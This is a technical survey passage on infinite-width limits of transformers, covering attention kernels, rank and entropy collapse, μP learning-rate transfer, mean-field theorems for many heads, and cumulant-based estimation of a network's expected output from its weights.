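If all pairs of tokens have correlation $\rho$, the output variance for given scores becomes $\rho + (1-\rho)V$, because a weighted average cannot remove what the tokens have in common. The correlation also makes the scores more alike, which lowers $V$. Both effects occur only because the tokens share the same matrices.

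### Simulations of the single layer

Sakai and colleagues tested their limit on four tokens with almost exactly these covariances, estimating each distribution from 50,000 samples. With two heads, the distribution of an output coordinate got steadily closer to the predicted one as the width rose from 16 to 64, 256 and 1,024. At width 256, scores divided by $\sqrt n$ had the predicted spread, while scores divided by $n$ clustered around zero.

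They also tested layers of width 256 with 1 and 256 heads, and both matched the theory closely. The single-head test is more informative, because with 256 heads the predicted excess kurtosis is about 0.001, so the histogram would also match an ordinary Gaussian.

The theorem is proved only for heads with full $n$ by $n$ matrices, but real heads project the tokens to a smaller dimension. Sakai and colleagues simulated heads of fixed size 64, using 1, 4 and 16 heads at widths 64, 256 and 1,024 respectively. The theorem's predictions stayed accurate in these simulations.

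Their result covers one attention layer at initialization, which may come after layers of other kinds. They say that extending it to several attention layers is challenging. The natural guess is that the same calculation can be repeated with a random kernel. One would draw the scores of the first layer, compute $K^{\text{out}}$, use it as the covariance for the scores of the second layer, and so on. The limit would again be a chain of Gaussian processes, like that of a network with bottlenecks, but no one has yet proved this for softmax attention with this scaling.

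### Attention kernels on real data

To get a formula for infinitely many heads, Hron and colleagues replaced the softmax with functions whose expectations they could compute. The simplest is the identity, which uses the raw scores as weights. The kernel becomes

$$K^{\text{out}}_{ii'}(x,x') = K_{ii'}(x,x')\sum_{j,j'}K_{jj'}(x,x')^2.$$

The layer multiplies the previous layer's kernel by a number that measures the overall similarity of the two inputs. It does not mix information across positions, as attention is usually meant to do. Even so, replacing the softmax with the identity improved the accuracy of finite networks on CIFAR-10, especially when layer normalization followed the attention layer.

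The kernels worked much better with positional information. Hron and colleagues mixed the input kernel with a matrix $R$ whose entries decrease with the distance between two positions. They compared two such attention kernels with earlier ones on the full CIFAR-10 training set, each on top of a stack of convolutional layers:

| Final layers | NNGP accuracy (%) | NTK accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened output | 65.5 | 66.3 |
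| Global average pooling | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Local average pooling | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Attention with positional information | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Attention with a residual connection | 80.7 | 80.1 |

Attention gains about three points over global pooling but less than one point over local pooling. We can learn little from these results about the limit with infinitely many heads, because the positional kernel in the table uses the softmax with division by $n$, and the residual kernel combines positions with weights from $R$ that do not depend on the image.

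The attention kernel correctly classified 86.1% of IMDb movie reviews as positive or negative, compared with 85.0% for a linear model on the average word vector. Attention helped more with a smaller training set and cruder word vectors, where the attention kernel reached 80.9% and the linear model 73.0%. A convolutional kernel did about as well in that setting, at 81.0%. The best systems at the time reached 97.4% on IMDb.

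### Rank collapse

In the four-token example, a single attention layer raises the correlation between tokens from 0 to 0.64. Further layers raise it until all tokens are practically the same vector. This is called *rank collapse* because the matrix of tokens then has rank one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that a network made only of attention layers collapses at a doubly exponential rate in the number of layers. A year later, Noci and colleagues showed that the gradients for the query and key matrices vanish when the rank collapses.

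The formula for $K^{\text{out}}$ explains the collapse. Suppose every token has variance $q$ and every pair has covariance $p$. Because attention weights sum to one, the layer changes these to

$$q' = p + (q-p)V,\qquad p' = p + (q-p)\sum_j A_{ij}A_{i'j}.$$

In a long sequence the last sum is close to zero, so $p$ hardly changes, while each layer multiplies the difference $q-p$, which distinguishes the tokens, by $V$. If tokens start with correlation 0.1 and $V=0.01$, the correlation rises to 0.92 after one layer and 0.999 after two.

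Larger scores would raise $V$ and slow the collapse, but they cause a different problem. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated $V$ for very long sequences by treating each row of attention weights as a random energy model, a standard model of disordered materials. They set the score variance to $\beta^2\log T$, for tokens of unit variance. As $T$ grows,

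$$V \to 0 \ \text{ if } \beta<\beta_c,\qquad V\to 1-\frac{\beta_c}{\beta}\ \text{ if } \beta>\beta_c,\qquad \beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}.$$

Below the threshold, attention spreads over so many tokens that the layer outputs their average. Above it, each query attends to only a few tokens. At $\beta = 2\beta_c$, $V$ is 1/2, the same value as if attention were split equally between two tokens. The random initial weights select these tokens, and training has difficulty changing the selection. Giorlandino and Goldt call this *entropy collapse*. In their one-layer experiments, models that started far above the threshold failed to train effectively.

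The usual initialization is well below the threshold. With unit score variance and 1,024 tokens, $\beta$ is about 0.38, whereas $\beta_c$ is 1.41 for uncorrelated tokens. The theory is exact only for infinitely long sequences, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect it to lose accuracy once $\beta$ exceeds about $\beta_c/2$. Their simulations with 1,024 tokens showed a gradual change instead of a sharp transition.

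*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also studies a logarithmic critical scale, at which attention concentrates on a few tokens but still adapts to their content. It derives limit theorems for quantities that an average of $V$ does not show, such as the largest attention weight. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025) finds the singular values of a softmax attention matrix in another limit, where the sequence length and the embedding dimension grow together.

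### Residual connections and layer normalization

Since large scores are not a solution, deep transformers rely on residual connections. If scores are small, so that $V\approx 0$, and a layer adds its output to $\alpha$ times its input, then $q' = p+\alpha^2q$ and $p' = (1+\alpha^2)p$. The ratio of what tokens share to what distinguishes them is $p/(q-p)$, and each layer multiplies it by $1+1/\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=1$ the ratio doubles with every layer, which raises a correlation from 0.1 to 0.99 in ten layers. To limit the ratio's total growth over $L$ layers to a factor of about $e$, $\alpha^2$ must be about $L$.

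This calculation applies if layer normalization follows the addition, as in the original transformer, because rescaling a token does not change the ratio. Many later models normalize only the input to each attention layer, not the main stream. The stream then grows while each layer's contribution stays bounded, so the shared part increases at most linearly instead of exponentially. In the same example with $\alpha=1$, the correlation after ten layers is 0.86 instead of 0.99. Giorlandino and Goldt likewise find that collapse takes many more layers with this arrangement. Their full calculation also includes the feedforward layers between the attention layers, using the recursion for fully connected networks.

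They used the calculation to draw a diagram of which values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should allow training, and tested it on 60-layer BERT-style models with short children's stories as data. The predicted similarity between tokens closely matched the measured similarity through the layers. Models that started in either collapsed regime failed to train, while those that started in the predicted trainable regime succeeded.

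Below the threshold, the theory predicts that query and key gradients vanish for very long sequences even if the tokens are diverse, yet models train well there. Giorlandino and Goldt attribute this to gradients that still reach the token embeddings through the residual connections. The first update then breaks the assumption that all pairs of tokens are equally similar, so the prediction no longer applies.

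That assumption also limits the theory for language models that predict the next word. In these models a token attends only to earlier ones, so tokens near the start average over few others and do not collapse in the same way. The theory approximates the behavior of tokens late in the sequence.

Another remedy is to subtract the sequence average from the attention output, which removes the shared part directly. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer models with this change trained in settings where standard attention failed.

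### The shaped transformer

The preceding calculations treat the kernel as a fixed number in each layer. *The Shaped Transformer* (Noci, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the depth $L$ and the width $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio, so that small random changes in each layer accumulate. The limit is finite only if each layer changes the covariance of the tokens slightly. Ordinary attention cannot meet this condition, because even with tiny scores it replaces every token with the average.

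Noci and colleagues therefore modify the attention matrix:

$$A = I + \operatorname{softmax}(\text{scores}) - \frac1T\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top.$$

The last term removes the uniform average, and the identity matrix $I$ makes each token attend mainly to itself. Dividing the scores by an additional factor of order $\sqrt n$ makes the softmax differ from uniform weights by only about $1/\sqrt n$. In the feedforward layers, a function whose two slopes differ from 1 by order $1/\sqrt n$ replaces ReLU.

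With residual connections that preserve the total variance, the covariance matrix $C$ of the tokens changes from layer to layer by

$$C_{\ell+1} = C_\ell + \frac{b(C_\ell)}{n} + \frac{\Sigma(C_\ell)^{1/2}\,\xi_\ell}{\sqrt n} + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $b$ and $\Sigma$ are explicit functions and $\xi_\ell$ is random noise with mean zero. Over a number of layers proportional to $n$, the systematic changes and the noise both add up to order one. The limit is a stochastic differential equation, with the ratio of depth to width as its time.

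The final outputs are Gaussian for a given covariance matrix, but the matrix itself is random. The limit in the theorem of Sakai and colleagues has the same form, but its randomness comes from the scores in a single layer with few heads. Here each layer's scores have a vanishing effect, and the randomness accumulates over depth, mostly from the other weight matrices, so adding heads would not remove it.

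In simulations with width 200 and 150 layers, the equation closely reproduced the distribution of correlations between tokens. Removing any one of the three changes to attention made the covariance degenerate at large depth. Gradients of the shaped network stayed stable in size, while those of standard transformers with normalized layer inputs vanished rapidly.

The theory guarantees the limit only as long as the covariance stays bounded, because $b$ grows with the cube of the covariance's entries. Noci and colleagues produced an explosion only by combining unrealistically large inputs with weak residual connections. In brief training tests, the shaped transformer without layer normalization learned about as fast as well-tuned standard transformers. Giorlandino and Goldt object to leaving out normalization because $\beta_c$ falls as the tokens grow, and a network with large tokens can therefore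 undergo entropy collapse.

Sharing weights across layers is a separate modeling choice. The shaped transformer uses new random matrices in each layer, whereas *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) uses the same attention parameters in every layer and randomizes only the feedforward layers. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) argues that models with tied layers are a principled approximation to trained deep transformers. That conclusion may not hold for random networks, because reusing one dense random matrix in a residual network changes the limit from the second step on.

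## Following shared weights through training

After the first gradient step, the entries of a weight matrix depend on the training data and on each other. Later steps add products of vectors that depend on the earlier updates. A theory of the trained network has to track these dependencies or show that they are negligible.

### A training run as one long program

Suppose that an $n$ by $n$ matrix starts as $W_0$. At step $s$ of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it multiplies a vector $z_s$ in the forward pass and receives an error signal $g_s$ in the backward pass, scaled so that its coordinates are of order 1. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss derivative $\chi_s$, the matrix after $t$ steps acts on a vector $z$ as

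$$W_t z = W_0 z - c\,\eta\sum_{s<t}\chi_s\,\frac{z_s\cdot z}{n}\,g_s.$$

Each term in the sum is a vector from an earlier pass times a number that involves an average over neurons. So $W_0$ and its transpose are still the only random matrices, and the whole training run is one tensor program. The covariance rule and the transpose rule give its limit.

If the network uses the matrix at several positions, time steps or tokens, the sum also runs over those uses, so a change to the matrix that comes from one use affects all the others. In the untied copy, each matrix receives only the contributions from its own use.

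The factor $c$ depends on how the output and the learning rate scale with width. In the NTK regime, $c = 1/\sqrt n$. In the mean-field regime, the learning rate grows in proportion to $n$ and $c = 1$, so the change in each neuron does not shrink with width.

### Training with a fixed kernel

Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, used such programs to prove that NTK training works for every architecture a tensor program can express. This includes recurrent, convolutional and attention networks with arbitrary weight sharing. In the limit, a training step on $x_t$ changes the output on $x$ by

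$$f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x) = -\eta\,\chi_t\,\Theta(x,x_t),$$

where $\Theta$ is the limiting kernel at initialization. Earlier proofs bounded how far the kernel moves during training, which usually required a new argument for each architecture.

The proof cannot treat $W^\top$ as independent of $W$, even though that assumption gives the correct kernel at initialization. In a network with two hidden layers, updating the first layer changes its activations by a vector that contains $W^\top g$. The next forward pass multiplies this vector by $W$, and the result includes a multiple of $g$, through which the first layer's update affects the output. For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and inputs normalized as in the first example, the NTK of an input with itself is 6, with 2 from each of the three layers of weights. Assuming independence would omit the first layer's contribution and make the predicted change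 a third too small. With ten hidden layers, it would omit nine of the eleven contributions.

The theorem assumes that the architecture, the data and the number of training steps stay fixed as the width grows, so it does not cover networks trained for longer as they get wider. The outputs before training stay random in the limit, so the neurons are independent only when we condition on those outputs.

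Features stay fixed in this limit, so reusing them for a second task would work no better than using random features. The limit suits wide networks whose measured kernel barely changes during training, but it cannot explain how a network learns a new internal mechanism.

### Keeping features moving

The *maximal update parametrization*, or μP, extends the mean-field scaling to deep networks. Yang and Edward Hu derived it in 2021 by classifying how initial weights, output factors and learning rates can scale with width. In μP, every layer changes as much as possible without the network becoming unstable.

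The initial weights in a hidden matrix of width $n$ have size about $1/\sqrt n$ and random signs, so a sum over $n$ of them is of order 1. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes are aligned with the incoming vector, so their effects add up to about $n$ times the learning rate. To keep this total of order 1, the learning rate has to shrink like $1/n$. Going from width 256 to width 4,096 divides it by 16.

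Engineers can use this rule to find a good learning rate on a small model and rescale it for a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer as successful if the best base learning rate at width $n$ approaches a positive constant as $n$ grows. A network can have a width limit without meeting this condition. Formal proofs are recent, and the first one covers only linear networks. Empirical tests go back further, first on transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters and later on ones of up to 10 billion, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

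Recent experiments suggest that learning rate transfer often works for reasons other than those given by the original theory. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) finds that μP's assumption about how updates align holds only briefly, at the start of training. After that, weight decay largely determines how fast the weights change relative to their size. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, growth from the updates eventually balances the decay, and the relative size of an update settles near $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. Standard weight decay keeps $\lambda$ fixed while μP lowers $\eta$ in proportion to width, so a network 16 times wider makes relative updates 4 times smaller. μP prescribes this scaling, but the updates are too small once the alignment has faded, and the learning rate fails to transfer. Independent weight decay, which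 keeps $\eta\lambda$ fixed across widths, transferred best, and standard weight decay did worse than no weight decay.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports research in which transfer worked mainly early in training and lasted longer only when weight decay was adjusted. Transfer also depends on the architecture. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds no transfer in the original nGPT, a transformer that normalizes its weights and activations, but nearly perfect transfer once the scaling rules are changed. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer across depth. Before relying on the rule, it is therefore safest to check the best learning rate at two or three widths, with the intended weight decay and a realistic training length.

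### How far finite networks are from the feature-learning limit

*Dynamical mean-field theory*, a method from physics, describes the limit in terms of a single typical neuron. The neuron's preactivation over training is a random process with a Gaussian part and a part that depends on the neuron's own earlier error signals. Other neurons are independent draws from the same process. Neurons influence each other only through averages such as the kernels, which are deterministic in the limit.

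Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how networks of finite width $n$ deviate from their infinite-width limit. Kernels and predictions fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt n$ between random initializations, and their means shift by about $1/n$. In two-layer networks, stronger feature learning reduces the fluctuations of the final predictions, which can bring the networks closer to their limit. In deeper networks, kernel fluctuations can build up from layer to layer.

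The leading finite-width corrections described simple tasks well, but larger training sets and more realistic tasks seemed to need higher-order ones. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, wider networks and those with stronger feature learning varied less between random seeds, as predicted. But finite width also changed the speed of training substantially, and averaging the predictions of many networks did not remove this. So a network can be too narrow for the infinite-width limit to predict how fast it learns, even when its results differ little between seeds.

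### When attention heads become identical

Enlarging a transformer's attention heads and adding more heads lead to different limits. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) used dynamical mean-field theory to derive both limits for a fixed number of training steps.

If the head size $n$ grows while the number of heads stays fixed, the attention scores must be divided by $n$, as in μP. The usual explanation is that training makes queries and keys correlated, so their dot product grows like $n$. Bordelon and colleagues found that smaller updates to queries and keys can avoid this growth, but that dividing by $\sqrt n$ still fails in the limit because the backpropagated signals diverge after two or more steps of SGD.

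Dividing the attention scores by $n$ makes all the heads identical in the infinite limit. At initialization every head has scores near zero and the same average products between its vectors. The limiting equations for a head involve only such averages, so all heads follow the same path, and the layer computes no more than a single head could. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the variance of attention between heads fell like $1/n^2$ with division by $n$, but did not fall with division by $\sqrt n$. Learning rates transferred about equally well across head sizes in both cases, so successful transfer at practical sizes is not evidence that the infinite limit exists.

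If instead the number of heads grows and their size stays fixed, the heads remain diverse. Each follows its own random process, and the limit contains a distribution of attention patterns. The network's output is still deterministic because it averages over the heads. A theory of specialized heads should use this limit.

Depth adds another trade-off. If each of $L$ layers adds its output with a factor of $1/L$, the layers can learn features, but their random contributions at initialization cancel almost completely. A factor of $1/\sqrt L$ preserves those contributions, but each layer then changes too little internally during training.

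### Theorems about infinitely many heads

Physicists' derivations of this kind are not rigorous. Three papers from 2026 prove results about the limit of infinitely many heads, but only one bounds how far SGD with finitely many heads deviates from that limit.

*A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) studies one causal attention layer, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The layer predicts the next token by averaging the outputs of $H$ heads of fixed size. It has no feedforward block, residual connection or layer normalization, and the matrix that produces the word scores is fixed. Inputs and head parameters must stay in bounded sets.

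Their first theorem shows that the best possible loss with $H$ heads is within $C/\sqrt H$ of the best possible loss with any distribution of heads. To prove this, they draw $H$ independent heads from a nearly optimal distribution and bound the error of the average. If no head's vector of word scores is longer than $B$, their proof gives $C = 4B$. For $B = 10$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would take 16 million heads.

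A second-order expansion gives a better rate under the same assumptions. The sampling error of the average has mean zero, so its first-order effect on the loss averages to zero. Huan and Yuan also prove that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss is at most 1/2. The gap is therefore at most $B^2/(4H)$, so 2,500 heads are enough in the same example. This proves that good heads exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds them.

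The second theorem concerns training. Heads start independent, but they soon become dependent because every update uses the combined prediction of all heads. Huan and Yuan therefore pair each real head with an imaginary one that starts from the same parameters and moves as it would among infinitely many heads. The imaginary heads stay independent, because the infinite population evolves deterministically. For step size $\varepsilon$ and total training time $T$, the losses of the finite and infinite models then differ by at most

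$$C_T\left[\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(\sqrt d + \sqrt{\log H} + a\bigr) + \frac{\sqrt L + \sqrt{\log(\lfloor T/\varepsilon\rfloor + 1)} + a}{\sqrt H}\right]$$

throughout training, with probability at least $1 - e^{-a^2}$. Here $d$ is the number of parameters per head and $L$ is the sequence length.

Huan and Yuan give no formula for $C_T$. Their proof uses Grönwall's inequality, which bounds an error that grows at a rate at most proportional to its size. The resulting bound grows like $e^{\kappa T}$ for some constant $\kappa$, so each extra unit of training time multiplies the number of heads required by about $e^{2\kappa}$. The step size $\varepsilon$ must also be very small. A head in GPT-3 has about 6.3 million parameters, so the term $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ is below 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1.6\times10^{-7}$.

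As training continues, the loss of the infinite model keeps falling and its distribution of heads approaches the set of stationary distributions. A stationary distribution need not be optimal, because even though no small change to an existing head lowers the loss, a very different head might.

Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, treat a deep residual transformer as a continuous flow through its layers. Tokens can attend in both directions, and the same distribution of heads acts at every depth. With $H$ heads drawn independently from that distribution, the error in the forward pass is at most

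$$C(T)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log H}{H}}.$$

In this bound $T$ is the network's depth, and the proof again allows $C(T)$ to grow exponentially. The theorem assumes independent heads, as at random initialization, so it has no constant that depends on training time and does not show that a trained transformer with $H$ heads is close to the infinite one.

Liu and Herty prove that the limiting equations for training infinitely many heads have a unique solution at all times, provided that weight decay confines the parameters. With a single layer and a convex loss, the objective is a convex function of the distribution of heads. Training with added noise then converges exponentially fast from any reasonable starting distribution to the optimum of a slightly modified objective. This result requires a further technical condition, which sufficiently strong weight decay ensures. Convexity fails in deep networks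 because each layer changes the tokens that later layers receive. For deep networks, they prove convergence only if the initial loss is small and the NTK satisfies certain conditions, one of which they assume without proof.

In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) give every depth its own distribution of heads. They fix the key matrix to the identity, which loses no generality because the query matrix can absorb the key matrix, and add a bias to the queries. A distribution can consist of $H$ separate points, so the model covers finite numbers of heads without assuming they are independent. Training follows a gradient flow, and the loss falls exponentially to its global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and the part of the NTK from the value matrices is positive at initialization. This result does not compare finite with infinite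 numbers of heads, so it has no approximation constant that could grow with time.

Barboni and colleagues also show when the NTK can distinguish the training inputs. For each input, attention returns an average token that is a function of the query. The condition is that no linear combination of these functions is constant unless all its coefficients are zero. This condition on the data replaces an assumption about random weights, and it holds with probability one for finite sets of tokens drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

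### Infinitely many tokens

Both deep theories also let the number of tokens go to infinity, which is a separate limit. Heads enter a layer through a simple average, so if they are independent, the law of large numbers applies directly. Each token, however, moves in response to all the others, so the tokens become dependent after the first layer. Liu and Herty handle this dependence by comparing the tokens with imaginary independent ones, much as Huan and Yuan do for heads.

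The resulting bound is much weaker, because for $N$ tokens with $d > 4$ coordinates the error in the token distribution shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$. With 64 coordinates, halving the bound takes $2^{64}$ times as many tokens. The theorem also assumes that the initial tokens are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on each other. For language models it is therefore better to keep the sequence length finite, as Huan and Yuan do, and take the limit only over heads.

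### Predicting when a copy head appears

The convergence theorems do not predict which mechanism a network will learn. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) makes such a prediction for a copy head, which attends from each token to the one before it. Copy heads form the first layer of *induction heads*, the mechanism language models use to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

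The model is a single attention head trained to output the previous token at every position. Like the Bayesian theories of convolution, the calculation starts from random weights and conditions on the training data. The embedding dimension goes to infinity, but the attention pattern stays a variable that the data can change. The outputs are Gaussian for given attention patterns, so the calculation does not require scores and values to be independent after training. By symmetry, the pattern can be described by two numbers, which measure how strongly the head attends to all tokens equally and how strongly it attends to the previous one.

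With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, for sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of 5. The shape of the softmax may explain the jump. If the previous token's score exceeds the others by 1, its attention weight rises from 4% to only 10%, but a lead of 4 raises it to 69%. The prior penalizes the square of the lead, so the penalty for the larger lead is 16 times as large. While the evidence is weak, the benefit is roughly proportional to the square of the attention weight, so it is about 47 times as large. Strong copying therefore outweighs its penalty with less training data than weak copying would need.

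Linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights, has no such threshold. The theory predicts that the head starts to attend equally to all tokens at about 23 sequences and shifts gradually toward copying at around 322. For long sequences of length $L$ and a vocabulary of size $V$, the data needed for copying grows like $L\ln^2 L$ with softmax attention and like $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ with linear attention.

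Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions with Adam and with a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian posterior. The measured attention patterns and losses closely matched the theory for both kinds of attention, and the predicted boundaries held when the researchers varied sequence length and vocabulary size. All softmax runs reached the global minimum, and for linear attention trained with Adam, they reported only the runs that did.

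The transition occurs as the training set grows, so the theory does not predict the training step at which a copy head would appear in a language model. The theory also relies on strong regularization, and its task directly rewards copying, whereas language models develop copy heads while learning to predict the next word. Lavie and colleagues argue that an abrupt transition gives no warning in observable quantities. In their model, however, one can calculate the threshold in advance, and copying is a local optimum before it becomes the best solution. Starting some training runs from a copying pattern might therefore reveal the mechanism before it appears in ordinary training.

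## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples

A width limit describes random networks as a group, but a safety question usually concerns one network whose weights are known. For example, in a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, the average output over random Gaussian inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below 0, although averaging over the weights as well gives 0. The typical size can be calculated from the kernel. Two random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their outputs have covariance 0.637, whose square root is about 0.8. The sign and value for a particular network depend on its weights, so the kernel cannot give them.

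Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's expected output from its weights, without running it on any input. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) They use wide-network theory to identify which parts of the calculation they can leave out.

### Cumulant propagation

The algorithm carries an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer, in the form of statistics of increasing order called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Cumulants above the second order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

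The version that stops at second order starts from an input with mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance. At each layer it does the following:

1. Multiply by the weights. The mean $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
2. Treat the preactivations as Gaussian, and compute the mean and variance of each neuron after the nonlinearity. These are one-dimensional integrals, with closed formulas for ReLU.
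3. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons by the average slopes of the nonlinearity at both neurons, $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(Y_i)]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(Y_j)]$, where $Y$ is the Gaussian from step 2.

The estimate is the mean after the last hidden layer, multiplied by the output weights. Higher-order versions also track third or fourth cumulants and use them to correct the results of steps 2 and 3.

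At any order, the algorithm treats the remaining cumulants as zero. A joint cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two independent groups, so this amounts to assuming that the variables have no further dependence on each other. ARC calls this a *presumption of independence*, after a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. It is a default, used without proof until someone points out a reason to expect dependence. The gradient independence assumption is different because Yang proved checkable conditions for using it.

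### One small layer by hand

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let two neurons have preactivations

$$z_1 = x_1,\qquad z_2 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2.$$

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each neuron has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and variance $0.5 - 0.399^2 \approx 0.341$. The average slope is 1/2, so step 3 gives a covariance of $0.6 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.150$.

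The exact covariance is 0.180. Step 3 keeps only the first term of a series,

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\phi(Y_i),\phi(Y_j)] = \sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi^{(k)}(Y_i)]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi^{(k)}(Y_j)]\,\Sigma_{ij}^k,$$

whose second term here is 0.029. In a wide random layer the correlations are much weaker. At width 256 they are typically about 0.06, and the second term is then only 2% of the first. For a neuron's covariance with itself the series doesn't help, because $\Sigma_{ii}$ does not shrink with width. Its first term would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is why step 2 computes variances directly.

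Suppose a neuron in the next layer has preactivation $s = h_1 + h_2$, the sum of the two ReLU outputs. The algorithm gives $s$ mean 0.798 and variance $0.341 + 0.341 + 2\times0.150 = 0.982$. If $s$ were Gaussian with this mean and variance, the mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ would be 0.916. But $s$ is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true mean is 0.798. The Gaussian estimate is too high because it puts 21% of the probability below zero, and ReLU raises those values to zero.

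The third cumulant of $s$ is 1.66. Including it changes the estimate by

$$\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'''(Y)] \approx \frac{1.66}{6}\times(-0.237) \approx -0.065,$$

which gives 0.850 and removes more than half of the error. (ReLU has a kink, so the average third derivative comes from integration by parts.)

### Why a few cumulants are enough

Two neurons are a hard case for the method. In a wide random layer, each preactivation is a sum of many terms with random signs, and the departures from a Gaussian mostly cancel. Wu and colleagues proved how fast they shrink with the width $n$ for polynomial activations:

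| Cumulant of the preactivations | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Mean or variance of a neuron | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Third order | $1/n$ |
| Fourth order, each neuron appearing an even number of times | $1/n$ |
| Fourth order, otherwise | $1/n^{3/2}$ |

Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ leaves a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$. When $K$ is odd, the algorithm must also track one number that summarizes the paired cumulants of order $K+1$, because these are as large as the unpaired ones of order $K$. In a test without this number or the direct treatment of variances, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

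The basic algorithm takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. For $K \ge 3$, storing the largest set of cumulants in factorized form reduces this to $n^K$. Sampling needs $n^K$ inputs for the same error, at $n^2$ operations each, or $n^{K+2}$ in total. For a general squared error $\varepsilon^2$, the algorithm is guaranteed to take on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, against $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. This guaranteed advantage is smaller than the one at a fixed $K$ because $K$ must be a whole number, so the algorithm sometimes does more work than the tolerance requires.

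The theorem holds when the number of layers is fixed, the activations are polynomial and $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$. Its error is averaged over random networks, so it does not bound the error for any particular network.

### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks and computed reference values from about 17 billion random inputs per network. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for the same amount of arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the factor was about 1,000. Results were similar for networks with tanh and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The algorithms often did worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody had optimized the code for the hardware.

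To study rare events, the researchers replaced the last activation with a threshold that outputs 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected output is a probability. They gave the third-order algorithm about as much arithmetic as 5,695 forward passes, enough for sampling to detect probabilities down to about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical relative error was still below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, around 2 in a million. It remained the best method down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller, around 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method was much more accurate than simply estimating zero.

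A simpler method, which samples the mean and variance of the last preactivation and extrapolates with a Gaussian, did worse, mostly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants. Adding a third cumulant estimated from samples helped, but a third cumulant propagated through the network was more accurate. So the Gaussian from the width limit is least reliable in the tail, which is the region that matters for safety estimates.

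The estimates are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can minimize them. Wu and colleagues used this to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16 without showing it any inputs. The method worked, but it was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent with comparable arithmetic per step, possibly because sampling errors are random and partly cancel over many steps, while the errors of the cumulant estimate are systematic.

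### Depth and the open challenge

Wu and colleagues conjecture that for $L$ hidden layers the algorithm's squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error does not grow with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order algorithm was already worse than sampling.

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd therefore opened a public contest in May 2026 to find better methods for random ReLU networks. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method but said that ARC strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling entirely. The warm-up round used eight layers of width 256, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* increased the number of layers to 32. Each entry could use compute equal to about 65,000 forward passes per network, and using less improved its score.

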